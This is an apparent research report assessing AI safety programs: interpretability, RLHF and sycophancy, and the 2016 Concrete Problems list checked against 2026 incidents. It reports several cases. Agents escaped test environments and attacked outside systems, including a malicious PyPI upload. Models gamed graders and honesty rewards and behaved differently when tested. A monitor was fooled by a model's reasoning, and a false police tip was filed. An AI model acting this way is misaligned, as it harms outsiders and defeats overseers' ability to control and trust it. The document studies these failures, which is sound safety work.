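Interpretability has its strongest claim to success in debugging. Sparse autoencoders exposed flaws in a dataset, and natural language autoencoders led Anthropic to faulty training examples for a model it was about to release. Potts wrote in August 2025 that he would be convinced if advanced interpretability played a meaningful part in solving a problem like GPT-4o's sycophancy. The work on the Russian answers comes close to that standard, though the fault was less serious. In each case, someone could have found the flaw by searching the data, but interpretability showed them what to search for.

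Interpretability has partly delivered on its promise to detect deception. Steering exposed some of the misbehavior that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had not shown when it recognized that it was being tested, and natural language autoencoders gave evidence of a motive that Mythos Preview never stated. But the best auditors without access to the training data missed the planted motive more than 80 percent of the time, so a clean result from such an audit is weak evidence that a model has no hidden motive.

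Interpretability has not produced explanations that ordinary users can trust. Some saliency maps looked convincing even when the network's weights were random, and the newest method produces fluent sentences that can be false. Experts can check each claim another way, but a patient or a loan applicant usually can't.

The linear probe has the clearest everyday use of any method that examines a network's internals. Alain and Bengio described it in 2016 as a way to understand a network's layers, but companies now have a reason to use it even if it doesn't help them understand the network.

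## Did training on human feedback make systems safer?

Training on human feedback has been a standard step in making chatbots for years, while linear probes have only recently found everyday uses. Human feedback training is the most widely adopted of the research programs in this report, but wide adoption alone does not show that it made systems safer.

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues wanted to train machines for tasks that nobody knows how to score, such as having a robot scramble an egg. An engineer would have to express "well scrambled" as a formula about the robot's sensor readings, and a robot that maximizes a slightly wrong formula may do something nobody wants. People can recognize a good scrambled egg without a formula, so the researchers had people compare short clips of a robot's behavior and trained it on their choices. About an hour of comparisons taught a simulated robot to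 do a backflip.

The method works only if people can tell which of two results is better, so Christiano regarded it as just a first step. The program therefore had a modest aim, teaching machines goals that people can recognize but not write down, and a much harder one, preparing to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors.

### From comparisons to behavior

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. They used three steps:

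1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them. Developers call this supervised fine-tuning.
2. The model writes four to nine answers to each of many other requests, and people rank them. A second network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers people prefer.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

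The second step uses a formula much like the one behind chess ratings. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

P = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Suppose someone asks whether antibiotics cure a cold. The reward model gives a score of 2.5 to an answer that correctly says no and 1.5 to an answer that says yes. The gap is 1, so the model predicts that a person will prefer the correct answer with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73 percent. If the person does, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the person prefers the wrong answer, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31, and training moves the two scores closer together. The prediction and the loss depend only on the gap, so adding 10 to every score would not change them.

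The formula has no term for truth, so if raters often prefer wrong answers because they sound kinder, the reward model learns to score those answers higher.

In the third step, the model earns the answer's score minus a penalty for changing too much:

score − β ln(p_new / p_old).

Here p_old is the probability the model gave the answer after the first step, p_new is the probability it gives now, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If an answer has become ten times as likely, the penalty is 2.3β. Without the penalty, the model would drift further toward odd answers that the reward model scores too highly.

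### What InstructGPT achieved in 2022

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write, rank and evaluate answers. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model over GPT-3 in 85 percent of comparisons, and in 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Preference scores mostly track general ability across models, but greater ability can't explain why they preferred a model less than a hundredth the size.

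Truthfulness improved too. On tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3.

The results on toxic language were more mixed. InstructGPT produced about 25 percent less of it than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful answers, about the same amount without that request, and much more when the prompt asked for toxic answers. The model trained only by imitation was the least toxic, though raters liked its answers least in that test. InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3.

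Ouyang and colleagues thought InstructGPT's greatest limitation might be that it usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm. They had told raters to put helpfulness first during training. They had also asked raters to flag potentially harmful answers, but stopped because this took too much guesswork about how people would use the answers, so the evidence from 2022 is about proxies for harm.

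InstructGPT showed an early sign of later trouble when it was asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. It offered several theories, such as that the sock helps the brain come out of its meditative state, and added that there was no hard evidence for any of them. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the model went along with false premises because it had seen few of them in training, and that it hedged because they had told raters to reward humility.

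Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2 percent of the computation used to train GPT-3 itself. By 2022, the program had largely achieved its modest aim, and its low computing requirements made it easy to adopt.

### What has joined or replaced it

Few developers still use exactly the 2022 recipe. Many now use direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. If the third step worked perfectly, each answer's score would equal β ln(p_new / p_old) plus a constant that is the same for all answers to a request. The constant cancels when we compare two answers, so developers can put this expression into the preference formula and train the language model directly on people's choices. The data still consists of raters' preferences, so their biases remain.

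Other methods rely less on human raters. For mathematics and programming, developers often reward answers that pass an automatic check, such as a test that the code runs correctly. They also have AI models judge answers by written rules. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a mix of reward signals for answers that are correct, helpful and safe, that follow the company's published rules, and that users like.

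### The update that flattered users

The last of those signals contributed to the best-known failure of this kind of training, the sycophantic version of GPT-4o that Potts discussed. OpenAI released it in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

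The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". So reinforcement learning had restrained sycophancy before a different mix of rewards encouraged it.

OpenAI's tests didn't catch the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's pre-release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and the company trusted the positive ratings.

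Sycophancy was not unique to that update. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. The study also tested models on 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51 percent of the time.

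In the most realistic of the study's three experiments, 800 people each discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25 percent more in the right than those who got a less agreeable one, and said they were about 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The researchers didn't follow up on what people actually did. Still, this result is closer to a measurement of harm than anything in the InstructGPT study.

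People also trusted the sycophantic chatbots more, rated their answers higher and were more eager to use them again. Adoption therefore doesn't prove that a system is safe. RLHF trains models to produce what people prefer, so we should expect people to like the results, including those that are bad for them.

### Is human feedback to blame?

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how raters' preferences can make a model more sycophantic. Suppose that after the imitation step, a model agrees with a user's false belief 30 percent of the time and corrects it 70 percent of the time. If agreeing answers score 1 point higher and β is 1, ideal training multiplies the odds of agreement by e, about 2.7, so the model agrees 54 percent of the time. If β is 0.5, the odds are multiplied by e² and the model agrees 76 percent of the time. Because training on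 rewards amplifies a tendency the model already has, a model that agreed only 1 percent of the time at first would reach just 3 percent with β at 1.

To measure how often reward models score agreement above correction, the researchers took questions with known answers and added a user's wrong suggestion to each. They had a model write 64 answers per question that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for 30 to 40 percent of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others. Human feedback therefore often teaches a model to correct people, but it fails on a large minority of questions even when the truth is easy to look up. This is discouraging for the harder aim of supervising work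 that people can't check.

Shapira and colleagues conjectured that the bias is worst when the person who asks the question also rates the answer, because someone with a mistaken belief tends to reward answers that agree with it. ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings come from the people who asked the questions. The researchers proposed subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. They proved that the right penalty would stop training from increasing sycophancy while changing the model as little as possible, but the penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement, and a model might learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

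Other researchers doubt that preferences are the main cause. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr et al., 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small models whose developers had published every stage. The table gives the scores before and after preference training, which used DPO or a closely related method. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

| Behavior | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
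|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct answer when the user objects | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Agreeing with the user's stated opinion | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Validating the user when giving advice | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. Most of the sycophancy was already present after the imitation step. The largest later increase, 11.7 points in how often OLMo 3 agreed with users' opinions, came from a final stage of training on automatically checked answers. Removing human raters from the last step therefore does not necessarily prevent sycophancy.

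These results don't fully rule out human feedback as a source of sycophancy. Much of the data that the three models imitated was written by chatbots that had themselves been through preference training. As Yang and colleagues acknowledged, the models may have picked up sycophancy that began with human raters in the training of other models. Blank and colleagues also reached a less favorable conclusion about OLMo 3 in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), finding that sycophancy emerged during DPO and that training the model only to imitate the preferred answers produced less than half the increase. OLMo 3 is the only model in the table whose scores rose on all three tests.

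Part of the disagreement comes from using "sycophancy" for different behaviors. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families. Models that had only learned to predict text already gave weight to a claim in the prompt, and more weight if it came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. But when a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", these models mostly kept their correct answers. Every version with further training gave in more often. In Tülu 3, the imitation step caused the largest increase and preference training reversed some of it, while in OLMo 2 the rate rose at every stage.

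Yao and colleagues also explained why some tests make trained models look better than they are. Further training made models much more certain of their answers, right or wrong, so a single wrong suggestion changed fewer answers. The suggestion still moved the probabilities about as much as before, and sometimes more.

The evidence so far suggests that human feedback amplifies some kinds of sycophancy and reduces others, depending on who gives the feedback and how developers use it. But the studies that trace sycophancy through training used small open models, and outside researchers can't run the same test on the models most people use.

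### Did it also speed up dangerous AI?

Whether RLHF did harm by making AI more profitable is harder to settle. Christiano publicly defended his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI in early 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. He guessed that it had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that RLHF was nearly the only thing that set ChatGPT apart from GPT-3. He credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success, and estimated that ChatGPT alone had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of investment would have, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft.

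Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the money than about its effect. Habryka put total yearly investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was 2 to 5 percent of it. Christiano was probably happy to accept that figure. He guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, and Habryka guessed eight to sixteen. These estimates are for the whole product, whereas Christiano's "few days" was for his own work. Habryka gave RLHF at least half the credit for ChatGPT's impact, which by his numbers would be at least four to eight weeks.

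In making his low estimate, Christiano assumed that OpenAI could have built much the same product by imitation alone. He thought ChatGPT took off because it was easy to use, OpenAI had trained it for conversation, and few people had noticed how good language models had become. The InstructGPT results suggest he somewhat underrated RLHF. Raters preferred InstructGPT 73 percent of the time to a model of the same size trained only by imitation. The comparison is a little unfair to imitation, however, because InstructGPT was also trained on rankings for 33,000 requests.

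Average preference may also be the wrong measure. Another commenter suspected that RLHF does more to prevent terrible answers than to improve good ones, and terrible answers matter a great deal to a company deciding whether to release a chatbot. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious in February 2023 for its hostility to users. One outsider guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. But others replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since earlier models without RLHF didn't share some of its obvious faults. Its access to web search also gave people another way to manipulate it.

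Habryka's high estimate assumes that competitors wouldn't soon have developed RLHF themselves. He noted that Anthropic was the only other company with its own RLHF system, and that many of its staff had come from OpenAI. The assumption looks weaker given that three of the 2017 paper's six authors worked at DeepMind, so a second large laboratory already knew the method, and researchers had been training machines on human ratings for years before that. Christiano also thought that John Schulman's team, which he believed had built ChatGPT, would have found RLHF or something just as good without him. Habryka answered that Schulman cared about safety and might have held back if someone had convinced him that RLHF would speed up commercial AI.

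Both the credit and the blame for Christiano's work on RLHF depend largely on whether others would soon have developed it without him. If they would have done so within months, his work did little to speed up AI or to make chatbots more truthful. Christiano replied to a version of this argument that doing something sooner, or differently, still matters. He also thought that holding RLHF back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then invest more abruptly once they realized their mistake.

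An experiment could test how much RLHF added. A company would train two copies of one model at equal cost, one by imitation alone and one with RLHF, and offer them to randomly chosen users. People would have to write all the examples for imitation, because existing chatbots' answers already reflect preference training. The company would count how often each copy said something hostile or dangerous when users provoked it, and how many users came back. Historians would need the plans and budgets of Google, DeepMind and Microsoft from 2021 and 2022 to find out whether competitors would have caught up anyway. If teams there were already working on RLHF for a chatbot, Habryka's estimate is probably much too high.

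## What became of the safety problems listed in 2016?

The 2016 list of safety problems is a fairer sample of research than the large programs discussed so far, because it includes ideas that never caught on. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) appeared when AI's recent successes were mostly in games, image recognition and speech. It focuses on accidents, in which a designer has an aim but the system does something harmful and unexpected. It names five problems and illustrates them all with an imaginary office-cleaning robot: side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight, safe exploration and distributional shift.

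"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" predicted that each problem on its list would matter more as systems became more complex and autonomous, and it suggested solutions. The predictions and solutions need separate scores, because a prediction can be right even if the suggested solution is wrong.

The forecasts should be treated with some caution. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" drew on about 170 earlier works, and most of the problems it lists had already been noticed. Some are also so broad that they were almost certain to appear. Amodei and Olah later helped found Anthropic, which supplied much of the recent evidence below and may tend to describe its findings in the list's terms.

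### Side effects

A robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room will knock over a vase in its path if that is even slightly faster. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but can't anticipate everything else it might break. Amodei and colleagues therefore suggested penalizing any change to the robot's surroundings.

The simplest version subtracts d(sᵢ, s₀), the distance between the room's current state and its starting state, from the robot's reward. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that the robot would then also resist changes made by other people. A better version compares the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing. But "doing nothing" is difficult to define, since a robot that suddenly stops acting while carrying a heavy box may drop it.

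In 2019 Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli turned the idea into a method called attainable utility preservation. Leaving out a scaling factor, the robot's reward for taking action a in state s becomes

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

R is the reward for the task, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each Qᵢ is the score the robot could still expect on some other goal if it switched to that goal afterward.

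Suppose knocking over the vase saves time worth 1 point. One of the other goals is to put the vase on a shelf, which would earn the robot 5 points if the vase is intact and 0 if it is broken. Breaking the vase doesn't affect the rest of the goals. If λ is 0.5, the penalty is 2.5 points, which is more than the 1 point gained, so the robot goes around. The penalty applies to gains as well as losses, so the robot is also penalized for acquiring much more power.

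One way to prevent side effects is to penalize a robot for changing its ability to achieve goals other than its assigned one. Nobody has to tell the robot that vases matter, and the other goals can be arbitrary. In 2020 Turner and two colleagues found that a single randomly generated goal was enough to prevent many side effects in SafeLife, a game-like world of moving patterns. This is close to the toy experiment that Amodei and colleagues had proposed as a first step, before real environments and entirely new tasks, but the best-known tests were all in simulation.

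The forecast itself was very accurate. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent had exploited an unknown flaw in its test environment to reach the internet. Over five days it broke into several outside computers to get into Hugging Face, an AI software company, apparently to find the test answers (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Anthropic then found four incidents in which Claude models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. In the most serious, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most programmers install Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

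In those four incidents, Claude's instructions wrongly stated that it had no internet access. In a separate test, Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Milder cases followed in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact.

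These models differ from the 2016 robot, which breaks the vase because its reward doesn't account for vases. When Anthropic reran the Mythos 5 incident from various points and made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm but mostly went ahead anyway, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic called this recklessness, and a penalty designed to make up for a robot's ignorance may not prevent it.

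Anthropic describes remedies that are simpler than an impact penalty. It asks outside testers to isolate their test environments, state in every prompt which targets and actions are allowed, and run monitors that can end the exercise. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reported that the company had also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. However, developers publish few details of their reward functions, so some may penalize impact.

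### Reward hacking

A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no messes can close its eyes. If its reward depends on how much bleach it uses, because bleach use normally goes with cleaning, it can pour the bleach down the drain. Amodei and colleagues called this reward hacking and expected it to become more common as agents became more complex. They also foresaw agents that tamper with whatever computes their reward. This forecast was more specific than most of the others, and therefore more likely to be wrong.

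Reward hacking, one of the problems listed in 2016, has since occurred in the training of leading models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. It had also learned to game a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers.

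Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether training can teach a model to pursue its grader's approval in general. The grader is the automatic process that scores a model's work. This is difficult to test, because a model that wants a high score and a model that wants to do what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right thing. The researchers separated the two by changing what the model believed:

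1. Take an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training.
2. Make two copies of each. Train one on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. Train the other on documents saying the reverse.
3. Give every copy a programming task that it can finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

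The late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 percent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The effect of this belief therefore grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training. Both were intermediate versions rather than the finished product, and the strength of the trend varied on other tasks, but this is good evidence that the problem can grow during training.

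Amodei and colleagues suggested ten remedies, which they called preliminary. Several resemble current practice, including careful engineering of the reward. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month, rebuilt the system, and flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for reward hacking, broken tasks or other faults. It put them back only after someone had fixed them. Some faulty environments still got through, partly because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

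Anthropic also measured what such faults can do by deliberately training a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor the public Claude models that Anthropic tested misbehaved to the same degree. The comparison shows that faulty environments can make a model much more dangerous, but not how much harm Anthropic's repairs prevented, because the company didn't train a second production model without them.

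Another remedy was the trip wire, a deliberate weakness that an agent could exploit but shouldn't. Anthropic now tests its models on a hacking exercise whose only solution lies outside the permitted targets. In a simulated version, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Amodei and colleagues warned in 2016 that a capable agent might "see through" a trip wire and avoid it. Højmark and colleagues found examples of this, in which some models recognized that a choice between the grader's wishes and the user's was a test and sided with the user for that reason.

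Adversarial blinding, a remedy that would keep an agent from learning how its reward is calculated, looks less practical now. It might work for a robot whose only information comes from its sensors, but a language model's training data probably includes a lot about how companies train and test language models.

### Scalable oversight

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes a cleaning robot that should throw away candy wrappers but put aside cell phones. The robot could ask people whether they have lost anything, but not about every object. Judging its work carefully might take hours, so training has to rely on a quicker check, such as whether the user seems happy on seeing the office. OpenAI used much the same signal when it rewarded GPT-4o for users' thumbs-up ratings.

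One solution the list proposed was to train a model to predict the reward from a limited number of real judgments. A year later Christiano and Amodei, who had both worked on the list, helped turn this into RLHF. Of the list's proposed solutions, this is the clearest success, though the idea was not new.

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed using a debate between two AI systems before a weaker judge to supervise work that people can't judge well enough for RLHF. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than the truth when an equally capable opponent is looking for flaws.

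Akbir Khan and colleagues ran the best-known large test of debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They used difficult questions about long stories, and each question had one right and one wrong answer. Two language models that could read the story argued for opposing answers. The judge couldn't read the story, but a program checked the debaters' quotations against it. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent when they answered without help. For language-model judges, the figures were 76 and 48 percent.

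The gains are large, but the judges lacked the text, not the ability to understand it. Supervising a system that reasons better than its judge may be harder. Later in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested weaker models as judges of stronger ones. Debate again helped when the judge couldn't see the text, but when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

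In critique, a simpler relative of debate, one model points out flaws and a person or another model decides. In 2024 OpenAI reported that people who checked ChatGPT's code with help from a critic model did better than unaided people 60 percent of the time, and said it was beginning to build such critics into its rating process. Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, published in 2022, has a model criticize and rewrite its own answers according to written principles. At least two frontier developers have therefore adopted some form of AI critique or announced plans to, but it is much less clear whether any frontier developer trains its main models by debate.

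AI review has become routine in monitoring too. To look for further incidents, Anthropic scanned 481 million records of its models' activity for signs of internet access and had Claude read the 9.2 million flagged records. At one minute per record, a person would need about 4,000 working years to read all 481 million.

The weakness that debate was supposed to address has also appeared. Anthropic found that new monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and this persuaded the monitor. A debate would have included a second model with an incentive to point out the contrary evidence. Debate therefore looks worth trying here, but the stories that Khan and colleagues used are very different from an agent's records, which can cover more than a day of work.

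### Safe exploration

A robot has to try things to learn. It should experiment with ways of mopping, but not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Amodei and colleagues thought exploring safely was probably the most studied of their five problems, so predicting that it would matter was not very bold.

The main method that followed was constrained reinforcement learning, in which the agent has to earn as much reward as it can while keeping the average of some other quantity, such as collisions per run, below a limit. If the limit is 25 collisions, a simple version of the method subtracts a penalty from the reward for each collision, raising the penalty when the agent averages more than 25 and lowering it when the average falls below 25. In 2019 Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Amodei published a set of simulated robot tasks called Safety Gym, on which this simple method kept to the limits more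 reliably than a more elaborate algorithm that Achiam had helped invent.

But such an agent learns how bad a collision is by colliding, so it may far exceed the limit during training even though it stays within it by the end. This is tolerable in a simulation, where collisions are harmless, but much less so for a robot in an office.

Companies that train language models mostly avoid damage during learning by letting the models explore in isolated computing environments. The 2016 list included this solution as "simulated exploration" and "bounded exploration". The forecast was only partly right, because the damage has been easier to contain than the robot example suggests.

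The containment isn't perfect. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and built a classifier that blocks escape attempts. It had to design the training version differently from the evaluation version so that the model wouldn't learn to evade the classifier. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved*, 2026). This closely resembles exploration in the 2016 sense, carried out on real websites whose owners hadn't agreed to it.

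Constrained learning has also been applied to language models. In 2023 researchers at Peking University published Safe RLHF, which treats helpfulness as the reward and harmful content as the cost. Leading developers may well do something similar, since they also have to balance helpfulness against harm, but it is hard to tell from what they publish.

### Distributional shift

A robot that learned to clean factory floors might use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash a pet with soap. Amodei and colleagues wanted systems that usually perform well in unfamiliar conditions and can detect when they are performing badly. It was already well known that learned systems make more mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, so predicting this problem deserves less credit than predicting reward hacking.

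Later in 2016 Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel published a simple detector that became the standard baseline. It treats an input as unfamiliar if the classifier gives its top answer a low probability. This works better than chance, but it fails when the classifier gives a wrong answer a high probability. If the robot's classifier labels a sleeping dog as a rug with 95 percent probability, the detector treats the image as familiar.

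Amodei and colleagues had also considered modeling the inputs and flagging any to which the model assigned a low probability. In 2018 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found a serious flaw in this idea. Several models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to photographs like those they were trained on. A detector built on these models would have rated the unfamiliar pictures as more normal.

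Training on more varied data, a less elegant method, did better. Amodei and colleagues listed this option, and one of them had found that it worked for speech recognition. They also proposed the challenge of building a speech system that stays well calibrated on noisy and accented recordings. OpenAI trained Whisper, released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of varied audio. It made about half as many errors as systems trained on one standard dataset when both were tested on other datasets. But it doesn't reliably indicate when it is performing badly. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Allison Koenecke and colleagues found that about 1 percent of its transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken.

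The 2026 incidents involved a new kind of situation, an exercise that its designers called a simulation but had connected to the real internet. Anthropic had never tested its models on such mixed signals. Mythos 5 kept concluding that it was in a simulation, but other copies of the model were much more likely to recognize a real system when Anthropic showed them the result of each step by itself. The model could often detect what was unusual, but it explained the evidence away during the task, so a better detector would have helped only if it could overrule the model's reasoning.

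Amodei and colleagues had hoped that an uncertain agent would gather information before acting, and another Claude model came closer to doing so. It spent a long time checking whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was using a complete replica, and began an attack. It stopped once it realized its mistake, but this may have been luck, because the model carried on in most of Anthropic's reruns.

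### Why some methods went unused

Impact penalties, constrained learning and detectors of unfamiliar inputs all attracted serious research, but companies mostly describe other protections in public. One possible reason is that the mathematics suited agents in simple simulations better than language models. An impact penalty requires a clear definition of "doing nothing" and an estimate of what the agent could still achieve after each possible action. Both are easy to define in a simulated room. But nobody can calculate how uploading a file to a public website will affect everything else a language model might later try to do.

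Simpler substitutes for the research may also have been good enough. Amodei and colleagues noted that engineers could often prevent disasters by programming in a few fixed rules, such as making a helicopter climb automatically when it gets too close to the ground. They expected this to fail once there were too many dangers to list. Isolating the whole system postponed that failure, since a model that can't reach the outside world can't damage it. If this is why the research went unused, developers should become more interested in it as they give agents access to real websites and accounts. Anthropic's response to the incidents is an early test of this prediction. So far the company has favored the substitutes, mainly adding isolation, monitoring and better training environments.

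The most convincing explanation for what became of the side effects problem is that developers built general systems in an unexpected way. Amodei and colleagues mostly imagined agents that learn what matters from their reward. Language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing before they receive any reward, and they learn from it that people don't want their vases broken. This solved much of the problem of listing everything a robot shouldn't break, but models may still take an action they recognize as potentially harmful, and the early methods offer little help with that.

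These explanations all concern the technology. The list classified accidents by what went wrong in a system's design. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) checked three of the list's five definitions against real cases to see what such a classification leaves out. The 2026 incidents suggest that it leaves out human mistakes. Anthropic's four cases began when an outside partner left a network connection open, which better algorithms would not have prevented. Human reviewers had also let faulty training environments through.

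The table gives a verdict on each problem. Confidence is lower where the verdict depends on what companies do without publishing it.

| Problem | Forecast | Main method studied | Present use | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Right: agents harmed outsiders while pursuing narrow tasks | Impact penalties | Unclear at frontier developers, which describe isolation, stated limits and blocking instead | High on the forecast, low on use |
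| Reward hacking | Right, and unusually specific | Careful reward design, trip wires | Both in use at Anthropic, with known gaps | High |
| Scalable oversight | Right | Learned rewards, critique, debate | Learned rewards are standard and AI critique is in use; debate is unclear | High, except on debate |
| Safe exploration | Partly right: simulation contained most of the danger | Constrained reinforcement learning | Unclear at frontier developers; isolated training environments are standard | Medium on the forecast, low on use |
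| Distributional shift | Right, but easy to predict | Detection of unfamiliar inputs | Unclear at frontier developers; varied training data is standard | High on the forecast, low on use |

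## Can researchers tell in advance which work will deliver?

These verdicts on the 2016 list took ten years to reach, but researchers have to choose projects before they know the results. They call the skill of choosing well "research taste". It is useful only if early judgments are right more often than guesses. This is hard to check because few researchers publish dated judgments, and fewer return to them, as Segerie did with his critique of interpretability. Two sets of judgments, from 2020 and 2021, are specific enough to compare with what followed.

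### Critch's ratings from 2020

Andrew Critch, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (November 2020), scored ten areas of AI research out of 10 on how much they helped existential safety, how much someone worried about existential risks could learn from them, and how neglected they were. He defined existential safety as preventing AI from posing risks comparable to human extinction or worse. He also forecast how neglected each area would be in 2030, and called all the scores entirely subjective.

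| Research area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect, 2020 → 2030 | How the judgment stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 6 → 2 | Partly right: useful for debugging, but its value for governing AI is undecided |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 7 → 5 | Undecided |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 7 | 5 → 4 | Undecided |
| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 3 → 2 | Undecided |
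| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 4 → 3 | Undecided |
| Side-effect minimization | 4 | 4 | 5 → 4 | The problem has appeared; use of the methods is unclear |
| Agent foundations (the theory of agents and decisions) | 3 | 8 | 8 → 7 | Undecided |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 6 | 4 → 0 | Undecided |
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 4 | 3 → 1 | Right that companies would want it; helpfulness undecided |
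| Preference learning, which includes RLHF | 1 | 4 | 1 → 0 | Right that companies would want it; helpfulness undecided |

Critch thought technical research could help most by preparing for rules that the public and governments would demand over the next 10 to 30 years. A company can easily call a demand impossible if the methods for meeting it are ten years away, but not if researchers have already published them. He therefore rated areas such as accountability and fairness highly. He also rated interpretability highly, partly because institutions that rely on AI might become opaque to one another, which would make cooperation harder.

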